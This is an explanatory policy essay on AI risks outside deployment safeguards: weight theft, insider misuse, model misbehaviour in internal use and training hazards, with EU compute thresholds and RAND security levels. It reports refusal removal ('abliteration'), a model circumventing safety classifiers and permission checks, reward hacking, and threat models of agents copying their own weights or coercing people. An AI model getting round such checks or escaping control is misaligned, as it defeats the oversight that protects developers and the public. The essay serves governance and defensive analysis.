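# AI risks that deployment safeguards cannot reduce: weight theft, internal use and training-time hazards

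## What deployment safeguards do, and the decision regulators face

Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from an AI model after its developer has released it. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and access controls limit who may use it through the developer's service, and for what. A developer that has strong safeguards, or that gives only a few partners access to its model, may well ask a regulator for lighter legal duties than those of a competitor that publishes everything.

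Some dangers arise outside the developer's service, though. Thieves can copy a model, staff can misuse it inside the company, or it can misbehave there, and some hazards arise during training. Working out which duties the safeguards are relevant to requires some knowledge of what a model physically is and at what stage of its life each safeguard applies.

### Weights

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers set them by training the network rather than by writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science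 by over 100 experts, explains that training repeatedly feeds examples through the network and adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong, until the outputs improve.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what the money buys ends up in the weights. They are data, so anyone who can reach the files can copy them. Whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or go on training it and so change how it behaves, with no further help from the company that made it. (RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, enough against the most capable states.)

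### A model's life before release

Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in what to refuse.

Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers train it on further examples of the desired behaviour and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model receives a score for what it does and training adjusts the weights towards higher scores. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. Refusal training is also part of post-training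 and uses much the same techniques that make a model better at programming.

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so testing starts before the model is finished. Refusals interfere with some tests. A team cannot learn much about how much help a model could give with a biological weapon if the model refuses to answer. Developers therefore also make helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with any request and receive no refusal training. The company's own staff and trusted testers use them. A helpful-only model is close in capability to the released version.

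*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the AI safety research group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Companies use some models this way for weeks or months before releasing them, and never release others.

Before releasing a model externally, the developer builds a system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and keeps updating it, often with more training, so earlier stages of the life cycle repeat.

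### What each safeguard is made of

Refusal training makes changes throughout the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. It adds no separate component that an engineer could remove, and every copy of the weights includes these changes. But anyone who can train a copy further can also train the refusals away. CBS News describes one common way of removing them, known as "abliteration", and found more than 8,000 models listed under that word on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

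Refusal training also differs from measures that try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, because a model that refuses to give information may still contain it. Developers can try to eliminate that information by removing hazardous material from the training data, or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a particular ability. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, but may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering errors are hard to avoid in such large datasets, and current unlearning methods are often not robust.

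Filters are a different kind of object. They are separate programs, usually smaller AI models known as classifiers, that run on the developer's servers alongside the main model. The company Anthropic's releases of 2026 show the arrangement unusually clearly. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one new model. Requests to Fable 5, the version for general use, pass through classifiers that flag those to do with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or the building of advanced AI. As *The Batch*-style summary would have it

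 in *Behold Mythos!*, a flagged request meets either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, with a notice to the user. Mythos 5 goes to a restricted circle of cyber defenders with those classifiers lifted in certain areas. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports Anthropic's own description of the layer: a configuration overlay that acts when the model runs and is distinct from the weights. Anthropic repeated the pattern in September, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains.

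According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos 5 for alignment, that is, to behave as its developer intends. Turning off some of its filters leaves its weights unchanged, so it does not become a helpful-only model, which has different weights.

Access controls rely less on AI than any other deployment safeguard. They consist of accounts, identity checks, contracts, the digital keys that let a customer's software call the model, and the developer's ability to cut a customer off. Monitoring supports them because a developer that finds signs of malicious use can close the accounts involved.

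Each of these layers can fail even where it applies. Bengio and colleagues cite one initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks, each of which got a leading model to break its developer's rules. Developers respond by combining safeguards, so that a filter may still block a request that gets past refusal training.

### Four ways to release a model

Bengio and colleagues describe seven grades of access, from fully closed to fully open, but four release modes are enough for deciding on legal duties.

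| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with suitable hardware | DeepSeek R1 |
| Public service | The developer and its hosts | Customers, through an app or their own software | Claude Fable 5 |
| Selected partners only | The developer and its hosts | Organisations the developer has vetted | Claude Mythos 5 |
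| Inside the company only | The developer and its hosts | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | Flamingo (Google) |

In practice, these modes overlap. Some public services let customers fine-tune a model, so an outsider can change its behaviour without having the weights. One set of weights can also be in several modes at once, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the day they launched. When a developer says it has "restricted release", a regulator therefore needs to know whether the restriction covers the weights or only one of the products built on them.

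Open release is the only mode a developer cannot reverse, because it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. With the other modes, a company can tighten a filter or close an account in an afternoon, and it can loosen a filter or admit more partners just as quickly.

### How a law picks out models for extra duties

Legislators cannot impose heavy duties on every AI model, and they cannot easily measure danger directly. Instead, they usually set a threshold on the number of computing operations used to train a model. This number, called compute, serves as a proxy for capability.

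The quantity is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a billion weights and about 17 trillion tokens comes to roughly 10^23 operations. That is the level at which the European Commission, in guidance on the EU AI Act, generally begins to treat a model that produces language, images or video as "general-purpose". With a hundred times as many weights and the same text, the total reaches 10^25.

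The Act imposes heavier duties on models whose regulatory designation is "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for such a decision include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes.

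A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. How safeguards bear on that argument is a separate legal question. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the duties stay in force while the Commission considers the case, and general-purpose obligations run from the start of pre-training. Classification can therefore come before the developer has built a filter or decided how to release the model.

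Compute has practical merits as a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before training, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A compute trigger also spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observed in mid-2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

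Compute thresholds also have well-known weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy that can go wrong. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which pre-training compute does not measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds remain a useful first screen but miss a class of deployments whose capability comes from how people use the model.

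The California report also objects that training compute does not reflect how a model is released. Two models trained with the same amount of compute fall on the same side of the threshold even if one developer posts its weights online and the other shows its model to nobody. A developer with a closely held model can fairly call that crude. A regulator can answer that the threshold exists to find capable models, and that restricting who can use a model does not make it less capable.

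### The request on the regulator's desk

The EU Act places four main extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

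A developer above the threshold may ask a regulator for lighter requirements. It may argue that its model is well guarded, and offer test results for its refusals and filters. Or it may argue that only a few vetted partners, or nobody outside the company, can use the model. The regulator can test the first claim by attacking the service, but needs customer lists, contracts and logs to check the second.

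Regulators have some reason to give such claims weight. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out, in its account of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, that guidance on the Act suggests staged and vetted access as one way to reduce systemic risk. If the law gave developers no credit for careful release, they would have one less reason to be careful. But a developer can change a safeguard that is outside the weights, and if a duty had lapsed because of that safeguard, the duty would have to resume when the safeguard changed.

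A regulator can grant some parts of the request and refuse others. Each duty addresses a hazard, and the case for lightening it depends on whether that hazard arises through the service where the safeguards operate. A fixed obligation is a duty that does not lapse or lighten when a developer adds safeguards or restricts release, while an adjustable obligation may reasonably vary with those measures. The regulator has to decide which duties it could justifiably lighten for a well-guarded or narrowly released model, and how to check the ones that remain.

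## Tracing each route to harm and marking where a safeguard acts

One way to make that decision is to list the routes by which a model could cause serious harm, follow each from start to finish, and mark every point where a deployment safeguard would act.

### The five routes

| Route | How the harm comes about | Deployment safeguards on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outside users (R1) | A customer gets harmful help through the developer's service | Refusal training, filters and access controls |
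| Theft of the weights (R2) | Someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | Refusal training, until the thief removes it |
| Misuse by staff (R3) | An employee or contractor turns the model to harmful ends | Whatever the company chooses to run on its own people |
| Misbehaviour in internal use (R4) | A model at work inside the company acts against its developer's intentions | Whatever the company chooses to run on its own systems |
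| Hazards during training (R5) | An unfinished model does damage while it practises tasks | Usually none |

An outsider who wants help with a pathogen must get past access controls, filters and refusal training in turn, and he may still lose his account if monitoring catches him. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, defines deployment mitigations as measures that stop bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities through the intended interfaces, which is the route this outsider takes.

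A thief avoids all of this except the model's own refusals. Accounts, filters and monitoring stay behind on the developer's servers. Shah and colleagues therefore put protection against theft in a separate class, security mitigations. One of their aims is to limit how many people can reach the weights on their own authority, by having staff work through interfaces that engineers can then harden. Other companies draw the same line. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of leading developers, which prescribe both weight security and deployment measures when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

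Employees and contractors already have internal access, so identity checks on customers do not affect them. They may have a helpful-only model, or permission to switch filters off for testing. The only obstacles to misuse are those the company imposes on them. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, for example, lists automatic monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and covers the security of the weights under a separate heading.

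When the model itself misbehaves, there may be no harmful request to refuse. For example, an engineer might ask it to repair a program, and it might disable a check that blocks its progress. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. In case training fails to produce a well-behaved model, their fallback is to treat it as computer security treats an untrusted insider, by monitoring it and restricting what it can reach. "Access control" here means limiting the model's permissions rather than choosing which customers to accept.

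Training can cause harm before a model is deployed. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and the score may reward the wrong ones. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* gives the example of a system that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. That did no damage, but a model that can write software and reach the internet has many more ways to score well that its developer never intended. The classifiers on a public service won't catch them because they don't monitor training.

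### METR's comparison with ordinary products

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised checking a model's safety and the company's security mainly in the run-up to public release. This practice was common in companies' policies and among outside testers, including METR.

METR argues that testing an AI model before deployment can come too late, because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. METR says pre-sale testing works well for cars, which are crash-tested, toys, which are checked for choking hazards, and medical devices, which go through clinical trials, because the main risk is to the consumer. It accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

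METR gives three ways this can happen. Someone may steal the weights or the secrets of how the company made them. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few people secretly deciding how to use very powerful systems. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) may pursue goals nobody intended. They might sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or gain human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR notes that this last danger could arise even during training. It thinks pathogens and nuclear technology are better comparisons than cars, since governments require strong security from the people who work on them long before the results are used.

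The most useful step for a regulator is in a METR footnote on what happens when a company stops offering, using or training a model. Taking the model off its public service ends the risk of misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use. But if the company stops training, someone could still steal the weights it has already produced, so keeping them remains a risk unless it has strong security.

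On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to bar foreign nationals, and the company suspended both models for every user because it could not verify nationality in real time. During the suspension, no customer could misuse either model through the service, but the weights still existed. The company began restoring access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. A government restriction can therefore affect internal use, but it has to cover staff as well as customers.

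METR says that tests before release are probably necessary and can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a company's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It also wants companies to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to secure their weights before building more powerful models. METR has since followed this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses companies rather than individual models and is designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone has released a model.

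METR was writing about tests, and extending its argument to safeguards takes a further step. A test run just before release comes too late for internal use, and a filter on the public service doesn't cover it. But a test result can help the security team as well as the release team, while a filter helps only where it runs. Refusal training, unlike a test or a filter, is part of the weights and goes wherever they go. Each of the other routes therefore has to be checked to see whether safeguards affect it.

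Models that never reach the public are the clearest case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Model 2 is noticeably better at many internal tasks and has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Outside customers cannot misuse a model they have no access to, but a thief could still steal it, and the company's staff and automated systems may be using it every day.

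### Adding up the routes

The argument can be written as a sum:

R = R1(1 − e) + R2 + R3 + R4 + R5

Each term from R1 to R5 is the expected harm from one route if the developer had no deployment safeguards. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, added up over a period such as a year. The letter e is the share of outside misuse that the safeguards stop, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

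Here e is a share of harm rather than a share of requests. A filter might block 99% of dangerous requests in a test but stop much less than 99% of the harm, because the few people able to do real damage are also likely to try hardest. Shah and colleagues allow for this in their safeguard tests by giving the attacking team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in more effort than the testers. They say that such tests show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A developer's reported value of e = 0.9 is therefore an estimate that relies on a good deal of judgement.

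Suppose outside misuse accounts for 60 units of expected harm, theft for 20, misuse by staff for 5, misbehaviour in internal use for 10 and training for 5. The right-hand column below shows an alternative in which outside misuse still accounts for 60 units but the other four routes total only 2. Both sets of figures are invented.

| Safeguards | Total when the other routes make up 40 units | Total when the other routes make up 2 units |
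|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0) | 100 | 62 |
| Strong (e = 0.9) | 46 | 8 |
| Perfect (e = 1) | 40 | 2 |

With 40 units on the other routes, strong safeguards cut the total by 54%, and even perfect ones leave 40 units. With 2 units on those routes, the same strong safeguards cut the total by 87%. Safeguards remove a fraction e(1 − s) of the original total, where s is the share that comes from theft, staff, misbehaviour and training together, and e is the fraction of the rest that safeguards remove. They can therefore never remove more than 1 − s of the total.

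A regulator can use this to see whether better safeguards could ever be enough. Suppose it will tolerate 10 units. In the right-hand column, a developer meets that limit once e reaches about 0.87. In the middle column, no filter is good enough, because the other routes alone total four times the limit. That developer would have to put further spending into securing the weights or monitoring internal use.

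So whether deployment safeguards are a minor matter depends on the size of the formula's other four terms. Only evidence about theft, internal use and training can show how large those terms are.

The sum also assumes that no harm is counted twice. Shah and colleagues point out that real cases may mix their categories, and give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious outsider to help it copy its own weights. A regulator could count that case as misbehaviour or as theft, but not both. Weakening the defences against either one makes such a case more likely.

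### The case for crediting safeguards against the whole

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would let good safeguards count towards a model's overall treatment. It proposes three tiers of access, from learning tools that almost anyone may use to frontier systems reserved for vetted organisations. An independent body would place each system by its capability, autonomy, domain, purpose and safety record. A system that has demonstrated its safety would get the broadest access its tier permits. If testers have shown that its safeguards can be removed, it would get the narrowest access or go provisionally into the tier above.

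It is reasonable for a rule to take a developer's safeguards into account, because a rule that ignored them would treat careful and careless companies alike. If outsiders account for nearly all the expected harm, as in the right-hand column, a company that stops them has made its model much less dangerous. A regulator that ignored this reduction would waste everyone's effort.

But Toh and Jain limit the credit. A developer cannot get a highly capable system into a lower tier by declaring that it is for education, and they think nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain level of capability. Their tiers determine who outside the company may have a capability. They contrast this with existing safety frameworks and regulation, which deal with what the developer must do. A system could deserve the widest access in its tier even if its weights are easy to steal.

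An older proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), draws a similar boundary. It would make the decision to deploy a model depend on a risk assessment, with rigorous checks on how reliable the safeguards are. If the assessors found that use of the model was extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even allowing for later enhancements, frontier AI rules would place no additional restrictions on its deployment. That finding would not imply that the developer may relax its security.

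Developers' own claims should be read the same way. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made "safe for general use". This amounts to a claim that R1(1 − e) is small, which could be true even if R2 were large. The US government asked for more than filters before it relaxed its export controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that officials stopped requiring a licence only after Anthropic made several promises about security.

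### Where safeguards reach the other routes

Deployment safeguards have some effect on the other routes in at least four places, and a developer could fairly claim some credit for each.

A stolen model still refuses harmful requests if the thief runs it unmodified. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that measures designed for open-weight models are likely to help with closed models that leak. It mentions Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version reportedly leaked before its planned open release. Another such measure is a watermark in the weights, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes as a way to identify copies even after someone has modified them. A watermark could help investigators trace a stolen model, but it would not stop the thief from using it.

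A thief who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. A current frontier model is bigger and would presumably cost more, but anyone able to steal one from a well-defended company could probably afford it. The thief might also take a helpful-only version, which has no refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safeguards that developers embed more deeply in a model, and describes the available approaches as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. For now, refusal training offers a little protection against careless or unskilled holders of a leaked copy, and almost none against a capable state.

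**Good behaviour inside the company.** Developers train models to respect instructions and limits as well as to refuse harmful requests, and that training works for staff as much as for customers. This is probably the largest overlap between safeguards for external and internal use. Shah and colleagues make a well-trained model their first line of defence against misalignment, ahead of monitoring and restricted permissions. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence of how this works in practice. Monitoring of internal use found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

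That is a low rate, although it could still mean dozens of cases per million completions. More importantly for a regulator, a good record of refusing customers is poor evidence of good conduct on internal tasks. For example, the same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, with human misuse and with claims of authorisation that it could not verify, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. A developer can claim credit for a model's good behaviour inside the company, but it should support the claim with observations of internal work and cannot extend it to helpful-only versions without testing them.

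**Filters on staff use.** A company can run its classifiers on its own staff, which reduces misuse in much the same way as it does with customers. But staff often have legitimate reasons to work without them, and an exception for a few can spread. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the episode is better evidence of a gap in coverage than of harm. The filters were working for the public throughout, so a test of the public service would have missed the gap.

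Shah and colleagues recommend that companies also monitor models during training, but they warn against using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop it. Penalising a model whenever a filter catches it could therefore make the filter less useful.

Restricting a model's release may make its weights harder to steal. A model runs on machines that hold its weights, and a popular public service needs many of them, sometimes in several companies' data centres. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces that the model is available through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, with some versions managed by Anthropic and others by Google. A model with a dozen customers could run in fewer places, which would give thieves fewer targets. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities also offers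 some protection.

But any reduction in theft risk comes from having fewer or better-protected copies of the weights, and limiting who can use a model does not guarantee either. Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly, but it shares its weights with the generally available Fable 5.1, so restricting access to it does not reduce the number of places from which those weights could be stolen. Even a model that a company never releases needs at least one copy that researchers can use.

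Narrow release could also make another route worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from 2026, argues that holding a model back while continuing to use it internally widens the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about. The author worries most about models that automate AI research. A badly aligned one could shape its successors long before outsiders could study it, so a delay that lowered R1 might raise R4. The author grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term and is far from confident about the overall balance. Still, because delay might raise R4, a regulator cannot assume that restricted release lowers every term in the sum.

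The overlaps change the figures in the earlier example but not its conclusion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that refusals in stolen weights remove 2 of the 20 units from theft, filters on staff remove 3 of their 5, and good behaviour removes 5 of the 10 from internal misbehaviour. The total for the four routes falls from 40 units to 30, and with e = 0.9 the overall total falls from 46 to 36. A developer that could demonstrate those reductions should get credit for them.

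A developer that shows its public service resists attack gives the regulator reason to believe that the remaining risk from outside misuse, R1(1 − e), is small. Any reduction in the risks from the other routes, R2 to R5, has to come from properties of the weights, which a thief may be able to train away, or from controls that the company applies to itself, which it can switch off without any customer noticing. Tests of the public service do not reliably reveal either. A developer that wants credit for reducing those risks therefore has to provide evidence from those routes, and until it does, the regulator should assume that its deployment safeguards have reduced only outside misuse.

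## Judging the risk that a model's weights are stolen

To judge the risk of theft, a regulator has to examine a developer's security rather than its deployment safeguards, and ask who could reach the weights and what would stop them. How much theft matters depends on how valuable a stolen copy would be.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a copy, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture (the way the network's layers fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. On these 2024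 figures, many people who could never afford to train such a model could afford to use one.

A stolen copy runs outside the developer's filters and account checks. Thiergart (2025) adds in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. The copy keeps the refusals the model was trained to give, but its new owner can remove them with further training.

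A thief may be able to remove a stolen model's safeguards without losing much of its ability. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. The two companies were advising businesses that download open models, but a thief can change a stolen model in the same ways once it is on their own server.

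Theft of access is a much smaller loss than theft of weights, because the victim can revoke a stolen key but not a copied set of weights. In 2026 criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models at the victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a bill of nearly $1 million. The attacker was supplying Jet Night, which resells stolen access for about $60 a month. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and revoked their keys. The provider's filters can also still act on requests made with a stolen key, because those requests go to its servers.

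### RAND's method

RAND set out to match security measures to the attackers they should stop. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. It also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are technical, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Others target suppliers, buildings or people, and include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

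RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used the vector successfully in the real world. It also listed a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but a list based only on public cases would leave out much of what intelligence agencies do.

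The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. Each score describes a single operation, which counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. An attacker who keeps trying is therefore more likely to succeed than the score for one operation suggests. For illustration, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

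RAND used the scores to build its five security levels. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack the measure guards against, then adjusted the assignments with the experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
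| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Best practice across the whole company, weights on servers only, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
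| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Reaching a security level does not guarantee protection, because RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by the attacks a system "can likely thwart" and SL5, more weakly still, by the attacks someone could plausibly claim it thwarts. A company also can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more in another. For example, strong passwords on the main copy of the weights don't protect a forgotten copy on a poorly secured machine.

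RAND designed the levels for five settings: training, research, internal deployment, a public service, and a customer's own premises. The first three need no outside customer. The framework therefore applies to a model in any release mode except open weights. RAND is explicit that the framework does not specify which level a given model needs. Someone else has to decide how dangerous the model would be if stolen and which thieves to plan for.

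### What the upper levels demand

RAND's SL3 addresses threats from insiders, which SL2 leaves out of its threat model even though insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the developer reduces the number of people authorised to access the weights, and staff work with the model through software that answers their requests without giving them the files. The developer also needs a programme to detect insider threats, as well as outside testers who try to act as a malicious employee would. These measures also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

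SL4 is meant to defend against attackers who may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. At the most critical points, the developer builds the protection into specialised equipment instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware. One important measure is confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine even while a processor is working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

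Another SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. RAND estimates that frontier weights take up terabytes, so a low limit makes them slow to copy and gives the security team much more time to notice a theft. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second and 185 days at one megabit per second.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Which view is right may depend partly on how many people the model serves. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out around 4 terabytes of text, at about four bytes per token. A limit loose enough for that service would let 2 terabytes of weights through in half a day. A model that answers only a few hundred staff could work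 under a far tighter limit. A narrow release can therefore make strong protection easier, but the developer still has to install the limit, and a regulator would want to see the limit itself.

At SL5 the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use, and puts security ahead of keeping the service running. It buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, or makes its own. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

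RAND found that experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, disputed the details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident about what SL2 means in practice, but should discuss a claim to have reached SL4 further before accepting it.

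### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into requirements that engineers can build to. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom hardware. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

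Thiergart and colleagues plan for the same top grade of attacker as RAND. Such an attacker's operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the company's own use rather than from customers. If so, the model that most needs SL5 could be one the company never releases.

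Their design puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no connection to outside networks. Systems that handle the weights directly sit in more restricted zones of that network, called weight enclaves, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. These requirements may rule out training a model across several sites the way companies do now.

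The remaining requirements cover buildings, chips, people and suppliers. The facilities follow a subset of US rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the computer around them. Commercial chips fall short. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, still depends on the main processor, and chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The design sorts staff into five tiers of vetting and monitoring according to what they can access. It also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, though this draft has no measures specific to such a model.

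Thiergart and colleagues are uncertain whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement. They report that nobody can reliably detect training data that an adversary has tampered with, and that long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a leading state, even with several layers of encryption. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the document, but according to its acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. A developer cannot yet be certified to this standard, and if a regulator demanded full SL5 today, nobody would know how to deliver it.

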